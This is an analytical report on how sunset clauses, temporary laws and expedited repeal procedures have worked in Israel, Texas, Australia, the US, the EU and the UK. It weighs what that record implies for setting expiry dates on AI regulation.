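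Both the belief and the finding can be right, because renewed laws accumulate. Suppose a parliament passes ten temporary laws a year, lets eight expire after two years and keeps renewing the other two. After 20 years, 16 of the short-lived laws and 40 of the renewed ones are in force. Someone reading the statute book will find that parliament keeps renewing 71% of the temporary laws in it, even though 80% of the temporary laws it passes expire on time. Scholars also tend to write about controversial laws that parliaments renewed rather than minor ones that expired.

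However, a law may expire because it failed, because it had done its job, or because nobody got round to renewing it, so expiry isn't the same as success. Some laws may also have expired only after several extensions. A simple count gives the same weight to a licence to shoot crows as to a ban on family reunification, both of which the Knesset passed as temporary measures. If parliaments let minor laws lapse and renew important ones, most temporary laws will expire while most of the important ones survive. The average expiry rate may therefore overstate how often AI rules that companies or security agencies care about would expire.

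The growth in temporary laws doesn't show that the Knesset became more experimental either. Bar-Siman-Tov says that his findings cast doubt on the link theorists often draw between temporary laws and better regulation. According to Kotler Hadari, governments used temporary laws to hide unresolved disagreements between ministries and to make it less likely that the High Court would strike a law down. In 68 laws, the wording of the end date left it unclear how long the law would last. The share of laws that were temporary kept growing, to 16% of those passed between 2015 and 2019 and then to 50 of the 74 passed in eight months of 2020, during a pandemic and under a fragile coalition.

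Israel may also be unusual, because the Knesset used sunset clauses more as it aged. *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions* (Dorssom, 2023) examined the legislatures of the 13 American colonies and early states from 1757 to 1795, and found that they used sunset clauses less as they became better paid, busier and more experienced. A legislature's politics at the time seem to matter at least as much as its maturity.

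### Agencies under review in Texas

American states provide a longer record for agencies than for laws. Texas has one of the most active systems, with 134 agencies and other bodies on its schedule, most of them on a 12-year cycle. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. They led Texas to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and to abolish another 54 whose work it moved or merged into other bodies. So about 7% of reviews ended in outright abolition and another 9% in a merger or transfer. (Many agencies have had more than one review, so the share of agencies that eventually closed must be higher.)

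Even when an agency expires, little may change for the public. In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it. But a separate law moved the lottery to the state licensing department, and people can still buy tickets. Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the 2024-25 cycle were legally exempt from abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

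The reviews do seem to produce many smaller changes. The commission says that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and that the process has saved or raised $1.1 billion for the state. These are its own figures, and some of the money is a forecast. The 2025 reviews are expected to save about $135 million net over five years, but that figure depends heavily on a plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes more efficiently. Texas could have adopted such a plan without threatening to abolish anything, although the deadline probably helped get it onto the agenda.

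People also try to add their own projects to a bill that has to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups have used sunset bills to make government larger, and wants to remove the "must pass" feature. The legislature pays attention to these bills because an agency will close without them, so removing that feature would weaken the sunset process. The complaint supports Kysar's view that a deadline gives lobbyists an opportunity, although it comes from people who wanted the process to close more agencies.

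### Ten-year expiry in Australia

Australia's ten-year limit applies to rules, not agencies. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), a rule usually expires on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration. An AI regulation registered on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, would expire on 1 April 2033. The government can defer an expiry. It can also move the date so that officials can review related rules together.

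The system makes it unlikely that a useful rule will lapse by accident. The Attorney-General has to give Parliament a list of the instruments due to expire on each date, up to 18 months ahead, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. Departments then decide whether to remake an instrument, repeal it or ask for more time. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, reviews each expiring instrument to see whether it still needs the rule, according to its page *Sunsetting*. But some of its instruments never expire, including those that set up zones to protect undersea cables. Companies may lay a cable expecting to use it for decades, so an exemption makes sense for these zones.

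Australia's ten-year expiry period for national delegated legislation was a compromise. Stephen Argument notes in *Recent Developments in the Regime for Sunsetting of Commonwealth Delegated Legislation* that four Australian states had used automatic expiry since the 1980s, and that the national parliament chose ten years over the states' shorter periods. Parliament also staggered the expiry dates for older rules. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 11*, instruments from before 1930 expired on April 1, 2015, so some had been in force for at least 85 years.

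The approaching deadlines may have encouraged a clear-out, but expiry was not the only way old rules were removed. In 2012, three years before that date, the government proposed a bill to let it repeal around 12,000 regulations in bulk, according to Penny Wong's *Gillard Government Cuts Red Tape* (2012). The best test of the system would be how many of the remaining instruments departments let lapse and how many they remade with little change, but such a count is hard to find. Without it, Australia shows that a government can apply automatic expiry to thousands of rules without obvious chaos, but not that the rules got better.

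### Whether sunset laws make states richer

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much bigger claim in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, which uses data on US states from 1963 to 2022 to estimate how sunset laws affect the size of a state's economy. Quandt writes in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adopting sunset provisions is associated with real GDP per person about 27%, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years.

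Their main method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy. Suppose that GDP per person rises from $30,000 to $36,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $28,000 to $33,000 over the same years in a state that doesn't. The adopting state gained $6,000 and the other gained $5,000, so the estimated effect of the law is $1,000. This estimate is correct only if both states would have gained the same amount without the law, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Jones and Quandt assume a weaker version, in which the trends would have been parallel after adjusting for measured differences between the states.

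States adopted sunset laws in different years, which complicates comparisons between them. Colorado passed its law in 1976. If its economy was still responding to that law in 1980, it would be a poor comparison for a state that adopted one that year. Methods for *staggered* adoption avoid this problem by comparing each year's adopters only with states that have not yet adopted a law. But 36 states had sunset laws by 1982, leaving only 14 for comparison.

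The other method, *synthetic control*, builds an artificial comparison for a single state. To study Tennessee, a researcher might mix 50% of one state's GDP per person, 30% of another's and 20% of a third's, because that mixture closely tracked Tennessee's for many years before its law. If Tennessee pulls ahead of the mixture after the law, the gap is the estimated effect.

The headline number is not very stable. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), a public release of data and code, reports an increase of 59.8%, or $14,000. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives a range of 27% to 60%. These are different results, since a $9,000 gain of 27% implies a starting point of about $33,000 per person, while a $14,000 gain of 59.8% implies about $23,000. Quandt also says that excluding states without a good match makes the average effect meaningfully smaller, and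 that some groups of adopters show small or negative effects. The gains tend to taper off about five years after adoption.

An effect of 27% is very hard to believe. A state would have to grow an extra 2.4 percentage points a year to be 27% richer after ten years. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so sunset laws would have more than doubled the normal growth rate for a decade. Since 36 states adopted them in about six years, the country should have had an enormous boom.

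It's also unclear what could have caused such a gain. Quandt and Jones think that sunset laws work mostly because states close low-value agencies and drop bad rules in the first rounds of review, which would explain why the gains fade. But Texas has abolished only 42 agencies and programmes outright in almost half a century, and its reported savings since 1985 come to about $35 per Texan in total. Lighter regulation could add more to the economy than it saves in the state budget, but probably not hundreds of times more.

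A more likely explanation is that other things were happening in the adopting states. Most of them passed their laws during the oil shocks of the 1970s and early 1980s, when the economies of energy-producing states moved very differently from the rest. For example, Alaska's oil pipeline opened in 1977, and the Mercatus Center lists Alaska among the ten states with the broadest kind of sunset review in 2010. If the adjustments did not fully account for oil, some of the boom would be wrongly counted as an effect of sunset laws. Dropping poorly matched states should remove part of this problem, and the estimate does shrink when Jones and Quandt drop them.

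States counted as having a sunset law also have very different arrangements. The Mercatus list sorts them into comprehensive, regulatory, selective and discretionary systems. Louisiana's was comprehensive, Colorado's covered regulatory bodies, and Wyoming's was discretionary. An average across all of these provides little evidence about any particular design.

Jones and Quandt's result for Tennessee is more believable. In 1991 the state adopted a system in which new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and its GDP per person ended up about $3,000 above that of its synthetic comparison. But Tennessee was the only clear success among the four states with expiry dates on rules or a similar reset. New Hampshire and Utah had positive but inconclusive results, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge. One clear result out of four could be luck or reflect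 something else about Tennessee, such as the large Saturn car factory that General Motors opened there in 1990.

Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which argued for more sunset provisions in its *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024), the year before the article came out. Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, a private company. These affiliations don't make their findings wrong, and they helpfully published their data and code, so critics can rerun the analysis. Quandt's summary is also fairly open about the weaknesses. Quandt and Jones acknowledge that earlier studies found no improvement in efficiency and no difference in spending between states with more and fewer sunset provisions. Unless independent researchers can reproduce a large effect, it seems safest to assume that sunset laws have had little or no effect on state economies.

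### The gap for fast-moving technology

The case for a sunset clause depends largely on whether it ends bad laws more often than good ones, and none of this research measures that. If 60% of a parliament's temporary laws expire, the parliament may have ended nearly all of the bad ones and kept the good ones, or it may have let laws lapse more or less at random. To find out which, someone would have to judge each law's quality without considering whether it survived. Evidence is also lacking for US federal regulation. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, favours regular cost-benefit reviews of major rules, but proposes a pilot study first to find out whether the reviews work.

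The studies also cover subjects that change more slowly than AI. A board that licenses barbers oversees much the same trade at its second review as at its first, so a reviewer can learn from its record. For the current Texas cycle, the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) schedules staff work to begin in September 2025 and the legislature's vote for between January and June 2027. A review can therefore take up to 21 months, which is longer than Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in service. By the time legislators voted on a rule about a particular AI model, their evidence could describe a product that was no longer available.

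Texas reviewers now ask whether an agency uses AI, how it oversees the systems and how they affect its work. That may produce useful information about AI in government, but it won't show whether a 12-year cycle, or even a three-year one, is short enough for rules about AI. Underhill and Ayres tested only five-year clauses, and Motsenok and colleagues varied the length of a policy but not how quickly its subject was changing. Lawmakers choosing an end date for an AI law still have to rely mostly on theory and on what happened to individual laws.

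## Case histories of laws that were renewed, lapsed or became permanent

The seven temporary laws in this section, from the United States, the EU and the UK, were chosen because they ended in very different ways. They can show how a renewal goes wrong, but their mix of outcomes doesn't indicate how often that happens. All seven are also famous, mostly because people fought over them, so the sample leaves out minor laws that expire without a fight.

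| Law | First end date | Later end dates and lapses | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USA PATRIOT Act, sections 206 and 215 | December 2005 | February 2006, March 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011, June 2015 (one-day lapse), December 2019, March 2020 | Lapsed since March 15, 2020 |
| FISA Section 702 | December 2012 | December 2017, January 2018, December 2023, April 2024, April 20, April 30 and June 12, 2026 | Lapsed, but surveillance can continue until March 17, 2027 |
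| Internet Tax Freedom Act | October 2001 (five-week lapse) | November 2003 (13-month lapse), November 2007, November 2014, then short extensions | Permanent since February 2016 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | September 2025 (six-week lapse) | January 2026 (lapse of a few days), September 2026, December 2026 | In force until December 11, 2026 |
| EU message-scanning exemption | August 2024 | April 2026 (lapse of over three months), April 2028 | In force until April 2028 |
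| UK Coronavirus Act 2020, temporary parts | March 2022 | A few provisions extended by up to six months | Expired |
| US assault weapons ban | September 2004 | None | Expired |

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and kept an end date on sections 206 and 215, two of the most disputed. Section 206 let investigators follow a target who switched phones, and section 215 let them demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, such as business records. The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004 to cover foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government, had the same end dates.

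The Bush and Obama administrations both pressed for renewal, and several of the extensions left little room for review. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists a two-month extension that Congress put in a defence spending act in December 2009. A member who objected to section 215 would have had to vote against the military's budget. Extensions of one year, three months and then four years followed. By 2019 the government had never used the lone wolf power, but Congress had renewed it every time. An unused power causes no scandals or visible failures, so a review has very little to examine.

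The 2006 renewal of Section 215 ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit its use, and the audits came out in 2007 and 2008. But the public versions did not disclose that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked that in 2013. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, they lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The leak clearly mattered more than the audits had. The deadline also mattered, because the section's supporters needed a bill to pass and its critics could demand changes in return.

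The final lapse, in March 2020, was closer to an accident. The House passed a renewal with some reforms four days before the deadline. The Senate instead approved a 77-day extension, but the House had left town, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In May the Senate passed an amended renewal by 80 to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. The powers ended because the two chambers had passed different versions of the renewal, though both had voted by wide margins to keep them.

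Congress has not restored the lapsed powers since, but that is weak evidence that nobody needed them. A grandfather clause (an exception for things already under way) lets agents keep using them in investigations that began before the deadline, and the FBI has other ways to get records.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collected messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI could search for those Americans' messages without a warrant, which is the main reason people dispute the law.

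Congress has made most of its changes to Section 702 when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Supporters count 56 changes in the 2024 renewal alone. So this sunset deadline did lead legislators to revise the law.

The 2024 renewal also required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on the FBI's searches within 545 days. The deadline was well timed, falling in October 2025, six months before the new end date. The report appeared in 2025 but did not settle the argument, as CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) describes. By the official count, searches using Americans' details fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, credited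 the 2024 reforms with a dramatic drop, but more than half of the fall came before Congress passed them. The inspector general also found that FBI staff had used a filter whose searches the bureau didn't track. Critics had good reason to distrust the count, since Congress needed it to judge the FBI and the bureau kept it itself.

Other factors largely decided whether Section 702 was renewed anyway. In April 2026 Republican leaders tried to extend the law for five years, and then for the 18 months that Trump had demanded. Both votes failed, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law by ten days. The House then passed a further six-week extension by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Then Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence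 agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day. Excluding two brief stopgaps, its renewals had run for five years, six years, two years, ten days and six weeks.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued because the law lets agencies keep using any court approval still in force when the law expires, and the court had approved another year of collection in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, which wants a warrant requirement, says in its briefing *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that a company that refuses to cooperate risks fines of $250,000 a day or more. Yahoo refused in 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 had lapsed, and the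 court ordered it to comply.

This arrangement protects agencies that have come to rely on the power. The government estimates that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). But the arrangement also makes the deadline less urgent, and more than five months after the lapse Congress had still not decided. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the next Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms.

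The effective deadline is therefore March 17, 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Some of the surveillance might then continue under a different legal authority without a vote in Congress.

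### A temporary tax ban that became permanent

Wyden also co-wrote the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, with Representative Chris Cox. For three years, it barred states and cities from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for extra taxes. Supporters argued that a young industry needed time to grow before thousands of local authorities could tax it.

The act set up a 19-member commission to study the question. The commission reported in April 2000 but without the two-thirds majority that the act required for a formal recommendation. Congress extended the ban for two years anyway, five weeks after it had lapsed. A second lapse, from November 2003 to December 2004, lasted longer because senators disagreed about whether the ban should cover broadband. Congress then backdated the renewal to the day the ban had expired, so a state that had used the lapse to tax internet access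 would have gained little.

The next renewal, for seven years, became law in 2007, a day before the deadline. In 2014 a group of senators tried to tie the renewal after that to their own bill on collecting sales tax from online shops, much as Kysar would have predicted. They failed, and Congress extended the ban for a few months at a time through spending bills. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent in a law about trade enforcement. Internet providers had lobbied for this and state governments against it. The permanent ban was also stricter, because it ended an exemption in the 1998 act that had let some states keep access taxes they already collected. The seven states still collecting them had until mid-2020 to stop.

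By 2016 the internet was no longer a young industry, so the original reason for the ban had gone. But ending the ban could have added a visible tax to millions of household bills, and few members of Congress would have wanted to be blamed for that. If Congress had done nothing, the states would have regained their power to tax, but each extension made that outcome harder to accept. The proposed three-year preemption of state AI laws could prove hard to end on time for the same reason.

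### A lapse that almost nobody wanted

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber attacks with each other and with the government. Congress passed it as part of a spending bill and set it to expire after ten years. The White House and industry wanted to keep it, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because the House had put its extension in a stopgap spending bill that stalled in the Senate over health insurance subsidies. Congress revived the law six weeks later, when the government shutdown ended.

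Congress has since relied on temporary extensions, none longer than eight months. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the law lapsed a second time, for a few days early in 2026, during another funding fight. The latest extension runs only to December 11, and Congress again put it in a spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

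A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stuck largely because of Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul says the law must include a provision on speech. Attaching the renewal to a government funding bill helps it get past Paul, who can hold up a stand-alone bill much more easily than one that funds the whole government. But the law then lapses when government funding does, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill instead and extend the law to 2035.

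It's hard to say how much damage the lapses did. Industry groups and officials warned that companies would share less, but they wanted the law renewed, and good measurements of sharing during the six weeks are hard to find. Information that companies had shared before the lapse stayed protected. The most plausible harm is that cautious companies had their lawyers check each new disclosure, a delay that matters when an attack is spreading quickly.

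Short renewals also cause problems. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who calls them "counterproductive". A company deciding whether to build a system for sharing threat data would want to know that the protection will last for years, not ten weeks. Ten weeks is also too short for Congress to review the law seriously. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts want a long-term renewal. But even a better review wouldn't have helped much, because Paul's condition is about speech and a study of threat sharing couldn't satisfy it.

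### The EU's message-scanning exemption

In December 2020 the EU's privacy rules for phone calls and texts began to cover messaging apps and webmail. Companies that scanned private messages for images of child abuse now faced legal risk, and Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. Over the following months, the US clearing house for reports of such images received fewer than half as many reports about the EU as before. The fall in reports doesn't mean that abuse fell, but Facebook's response suggests that at least one large company will quickly stop a practice when it loses legal permission for it.

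The EU passed an exemption in 2021 that allowed voluntary scanning until August 3, 2024, by which time it expected to have a permanent law. It did not have one, so it extended the exemption to April 3, 2026. It based the extension on an evaluation that the exemption required the European Commission to publish. The Commission found the data from companies and governments too patchy to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate.

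There was still no permanent law in April 2026, and this time the exemption expired because the EU's institutions failed to agree on an extension. Parliament had rejected a proposal from the member states that would have let scanning continue without judicial review, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. In late June the member states moved to revive the exemption, which Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) warned could backfire. Parliament agreed to an urgent procedure, according to Lekander's *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules* (2026). On July 9 it voted for what European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) calls a more limited exemption, no longer asking for judicial review but only for encrypted messages to be left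 out. Later that month the member states reinstated the exemption until April 8, 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

The lapse put pressure on both sides, and Parliament, which had refused the earlier terms, seems to have conceded more than it wanted to. The new expiry date, like the old one, is a guess about when the permanent law will be ready. A sunset tied to that law's adoption would have avoided the gap, but without a fixed date negotiators would have had even less reason to finish.

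### Two laws that ended on schedule

The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days in March 2020. Most of it was set to expire after two years, and every six months the House of Commons had to vote on whether to keep the temporary parts. MPs kept them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021.

These reviews had little effect on the votes. MPs could only accept or reject all the temporary powers together, so rejecting one also meant voting against help for hospitals and courts. By the second vote, the Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed the criminal charges brought under the act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that every one was wrong, but MPs still renewed those powers. Ministers could switch off individual provisions early, and they ended these powers late in 2021.

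Most of the rest expired on time in March 2022. The government lost little, because the emergency was fading and it had made most of its lockdown rules under a permanent public health law from 1984. It kept the powers it still wanted by other means. Ministers extended the powers for remote court hearings by a few months, until a new criminal justice act made them permanent.

The US ban on assault weapons also ended on its original date, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had first approved the ban by only two votes, and its supporters accepted a ten-year limit as one of the concessions needed to pass it. Owners could keep and resell anything made before the ban.

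That exception made the ban very hard to evaluate. The law required an early study of its effects, which the criminologist Christopher Koper and colleagues updated for the Justice Department in 2004, a few months before the ban expired. They expected that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at most, possibly too small to measure. They also thought it was too early to judge the limit on magazines, because millions of older magazines were still in circulation. Ten years had not produced a clear answer, which makes this a case of slow learning in the terms of the earlier worked example.

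The evaluation probably didn't decide the outcome. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal of the ban to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The bill's supporters wanted to protect gun makers, but not enough to accept the ban. Attaching a renewal to another bill therefore saves a law only if that bill must pass. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one.

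The ban also lacked the kind of supporters who kept some of the other laws in force. Intelligence agencies depended on Section 702, and internet providers gained directly from the tax ban. The people whom a gun ban might save don't know who they are, while gun makers knew what they would gain from its expiry. This pattern fits Pierson's account of how laws create their own defenders, though seven chosen cases can't establish it as a rule.

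After the ban expired, manufacturers sold large numbers of the rifles it had covered. By 2022 their trade association estimated that Americans had more than 24 million AR-15-style and similar rifles, including some made before the ban or built to comply with it. The House passed a new ban that July by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not pass it. Even that bill would have let people keep the rifles they already owned.

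## The record of procedures for repealing rules quickly

Of those seven laws, only the UK's Coronavirus Act included a quick way to end its powers before they expired. Expedited repeal procedures allow this, and they can also be used on rules that have no end date. The US has one for regulations and another for emergency powers. Congress has used the procedure for regulations at least 43 times, but has apparently ended only one emergency with the other.

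### The Congressional Review Act

Congress lets federal agencies write rules that fill in the details of many laws. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution disapproving the rule. The resolution must reject the whole rule, because the act doesn't allow amendments.

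Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote. The Congressional Review Act limits Senate debate on a resolution to repeal an agency's rule to ten hours, so a simple majority is enough if the Senate votes within 60 of its session days. The House also needs only a simple majority. The president can sign or veto the resolution, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A successful resolution voids the rule as if it had never taken effect. The agency can't issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law specifically authorises it.

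The procedure can be quick. In November 2000, after about ten years of work, the Labor Department issued a rule to protect workers from repetitive strain injuries. The following March, the Senate and the House voted on consecutive days to cancel it, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution within two weeks.

Bush had replaced Bill Clinton, whose administration wrote the rule, and repeals usually follow a change of president like this one. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that tracks these resolutions, notes that a president is very unlikely to sign the repeal of a rule from his own administration. A new president can repeal his predecessor's late rules because the 60-day period restarts in the next session if Congress adjourns before it ends. The Congress that met in January 2025 could therefore cancel rules that the Biden administration had issued since August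 16, 2024.

| Years | Repeals signed | Signed by | Mainly aimed at rules from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2000 | 0 | | |
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton administration |
| 2002–2016 | 0 | | |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Trump | Obama administration |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | | |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | First Trump administration |
| 2022–2024 | 0 | | |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden administration |
| 2026, to the end of April | At least 1 | Trump | Biden administration |

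In every year with a repeal, one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 vetoed resolutions, 11 of them vetoed by Biden in 2023 and 2024. Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

The act therefore lets a new majority repeal its predecessor's recent rules, but it does little to correct mistakes in general. If an agency issued a bad AI rule early in a president's term, the 60 days would almost certainly run out while that president was still in office. A good rule issued in the same president's last autumn could be repealed by the following spring.

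Agencies plan around this. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* that the administration finished its most important rules by early 2024, before the vulnerable period began. Of the more than 100 major rules it issued during that period without a court-ordered deadline, Congress cancelled only two. Revesz is defending his own office's work, but leading Republicans also acknowledged that few consequential rules were available to cancel, and one of the 22 repeals in 2025 concerned motor vehicles in a single national park.

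### How the act came to reach older decisions

Nine of the 2025 repeals targeted actions that agencies had not treated as rules when taking them. Three of these actions were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government's. The Republican majority voted to repeal the waivers even though the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its procedures, had both said that the Congressional Review Act didn't cover them.

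The other six were plans for managing federal land. Agencies had never sent them to Congress, so the 60-day clock had never started. When Republicans asked the GAO whether the plans counted as rules, it said yes, and the clock started. The oldest plan dated from 2022. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), agencies could protect themselves by notifying Congress of such decisions from the start.

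In April 2026 Congress used the act to cancel a 20-year ban on new mining in part of a Minnesota forest, more than three years after the Biden administration imposed it. The Senate vote was 50 to 49, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, which would have been ten votes short under the usual 60-vote threshold.

Missing the time limit can still make repeal harder. Senator Mike Lee of Utah wanted the Senate to pass a resolution canceling the management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument, but it did not vote by June 11, 2026, its 60th session day. The Sierra Club (2026), which campaigned against the resolution, says Lee would now need 60 votes.

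Republicans have kept using the act since losing the midterm elections. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to cancel federal approval of California's pollution rules for ships at berth, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026) reports Governor Gavin Newsom's complaint that a federal court had already found it unlawful for the administration to submit such approvals to Congress. Once Democrats take control of Congress in January, successful repeals will probably become rare again, because Trump can veto any resolution against his own agencies' rules.

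If an AI preemption law let a federal agency grant exceptions to individual states, a narrow majority in Congress might be able to cancel those exceptions in the same way as in the California cases.

### When a repeal is harder to undo than the rule

The ban on reissuing a similar rule makes a rule easier to cancel than to restore. A simple majority can cancel a rule, but authorising a similar one takes an ordinary law, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. This is a legal form of lock-in, because the ban makes the repeal harder to reverse from the day the president signs it. The Labor Department has not issued a general rule on repetitive strain injuries since 2001, although opposition from employers may explain this just as well as the ban does.

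It is not yet settled how strict the ban is. The Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that two agencies had reissued cancelled rules, the Labor Department in 2019 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. In both cases a statute still required the agency to write a rule on the subject. Revesz reports that a federal appeals court recently read the ban narrowly, and his organisation has urged another court to do the same.

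The uncertainty may deter an agency from writing a new rule. Suppose Congress cancelled a rule requiring outside audits of large AI developers because the audits cost too much. If a cheaper method existed two years later, the agency would have to decide whether a rule based on it was different enough from the cancelled one, knowing that any developer could sue. A legislature that wants to learn from experience should not want that ban, because it gives the first repeal more weight than any later evidence.

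### The National Emergencies Act

A US president who declares a national emergency gains access to special powers in other laws, such as the power to block foreign property. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit the use of these powers. Under the Act, an emergency expires after one year unless the president renews it, which requires only notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Congress must also consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it has mostly ignored that duty.

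The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature (POGO, *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*). The Supreme Court ruled out this kind of procedure in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The House had voted to overrule immigration officials who let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the country. The court held that Congress can't make a legally binding decision of this kind unless both chambers pass it and the president has a chance to veto it.

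Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to fit the ruling. It kept a fast track, which requires a committee to report a resolution within 15 days and the chamber to vote within three more days. But the president can now veto the resolution. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up from 218 and 51.

In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency at the border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 for a resolution to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Under the 1976 version of the National Emergencies Act, the two chambers' votes would have been enough to end the emergency.

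The one clear success came in April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency about a month earlier than he had planned. But presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act by February 2026, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The oldest, on Iran, dates from 1979, so presidents have renewed it more than 40 times.

Many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress doesn't want to end, so the total overstates the conflict. Even so, an expiry date is a weak check when the person who holds the power can renew it. Under an ordinary sunset clause, either chamber of Congress can also refuse to renew, but here only the president can, and the president is the one person who would lose power by refusing. The president doesn't have to persuade anybody or produce any evidence to renew an emergency each year.

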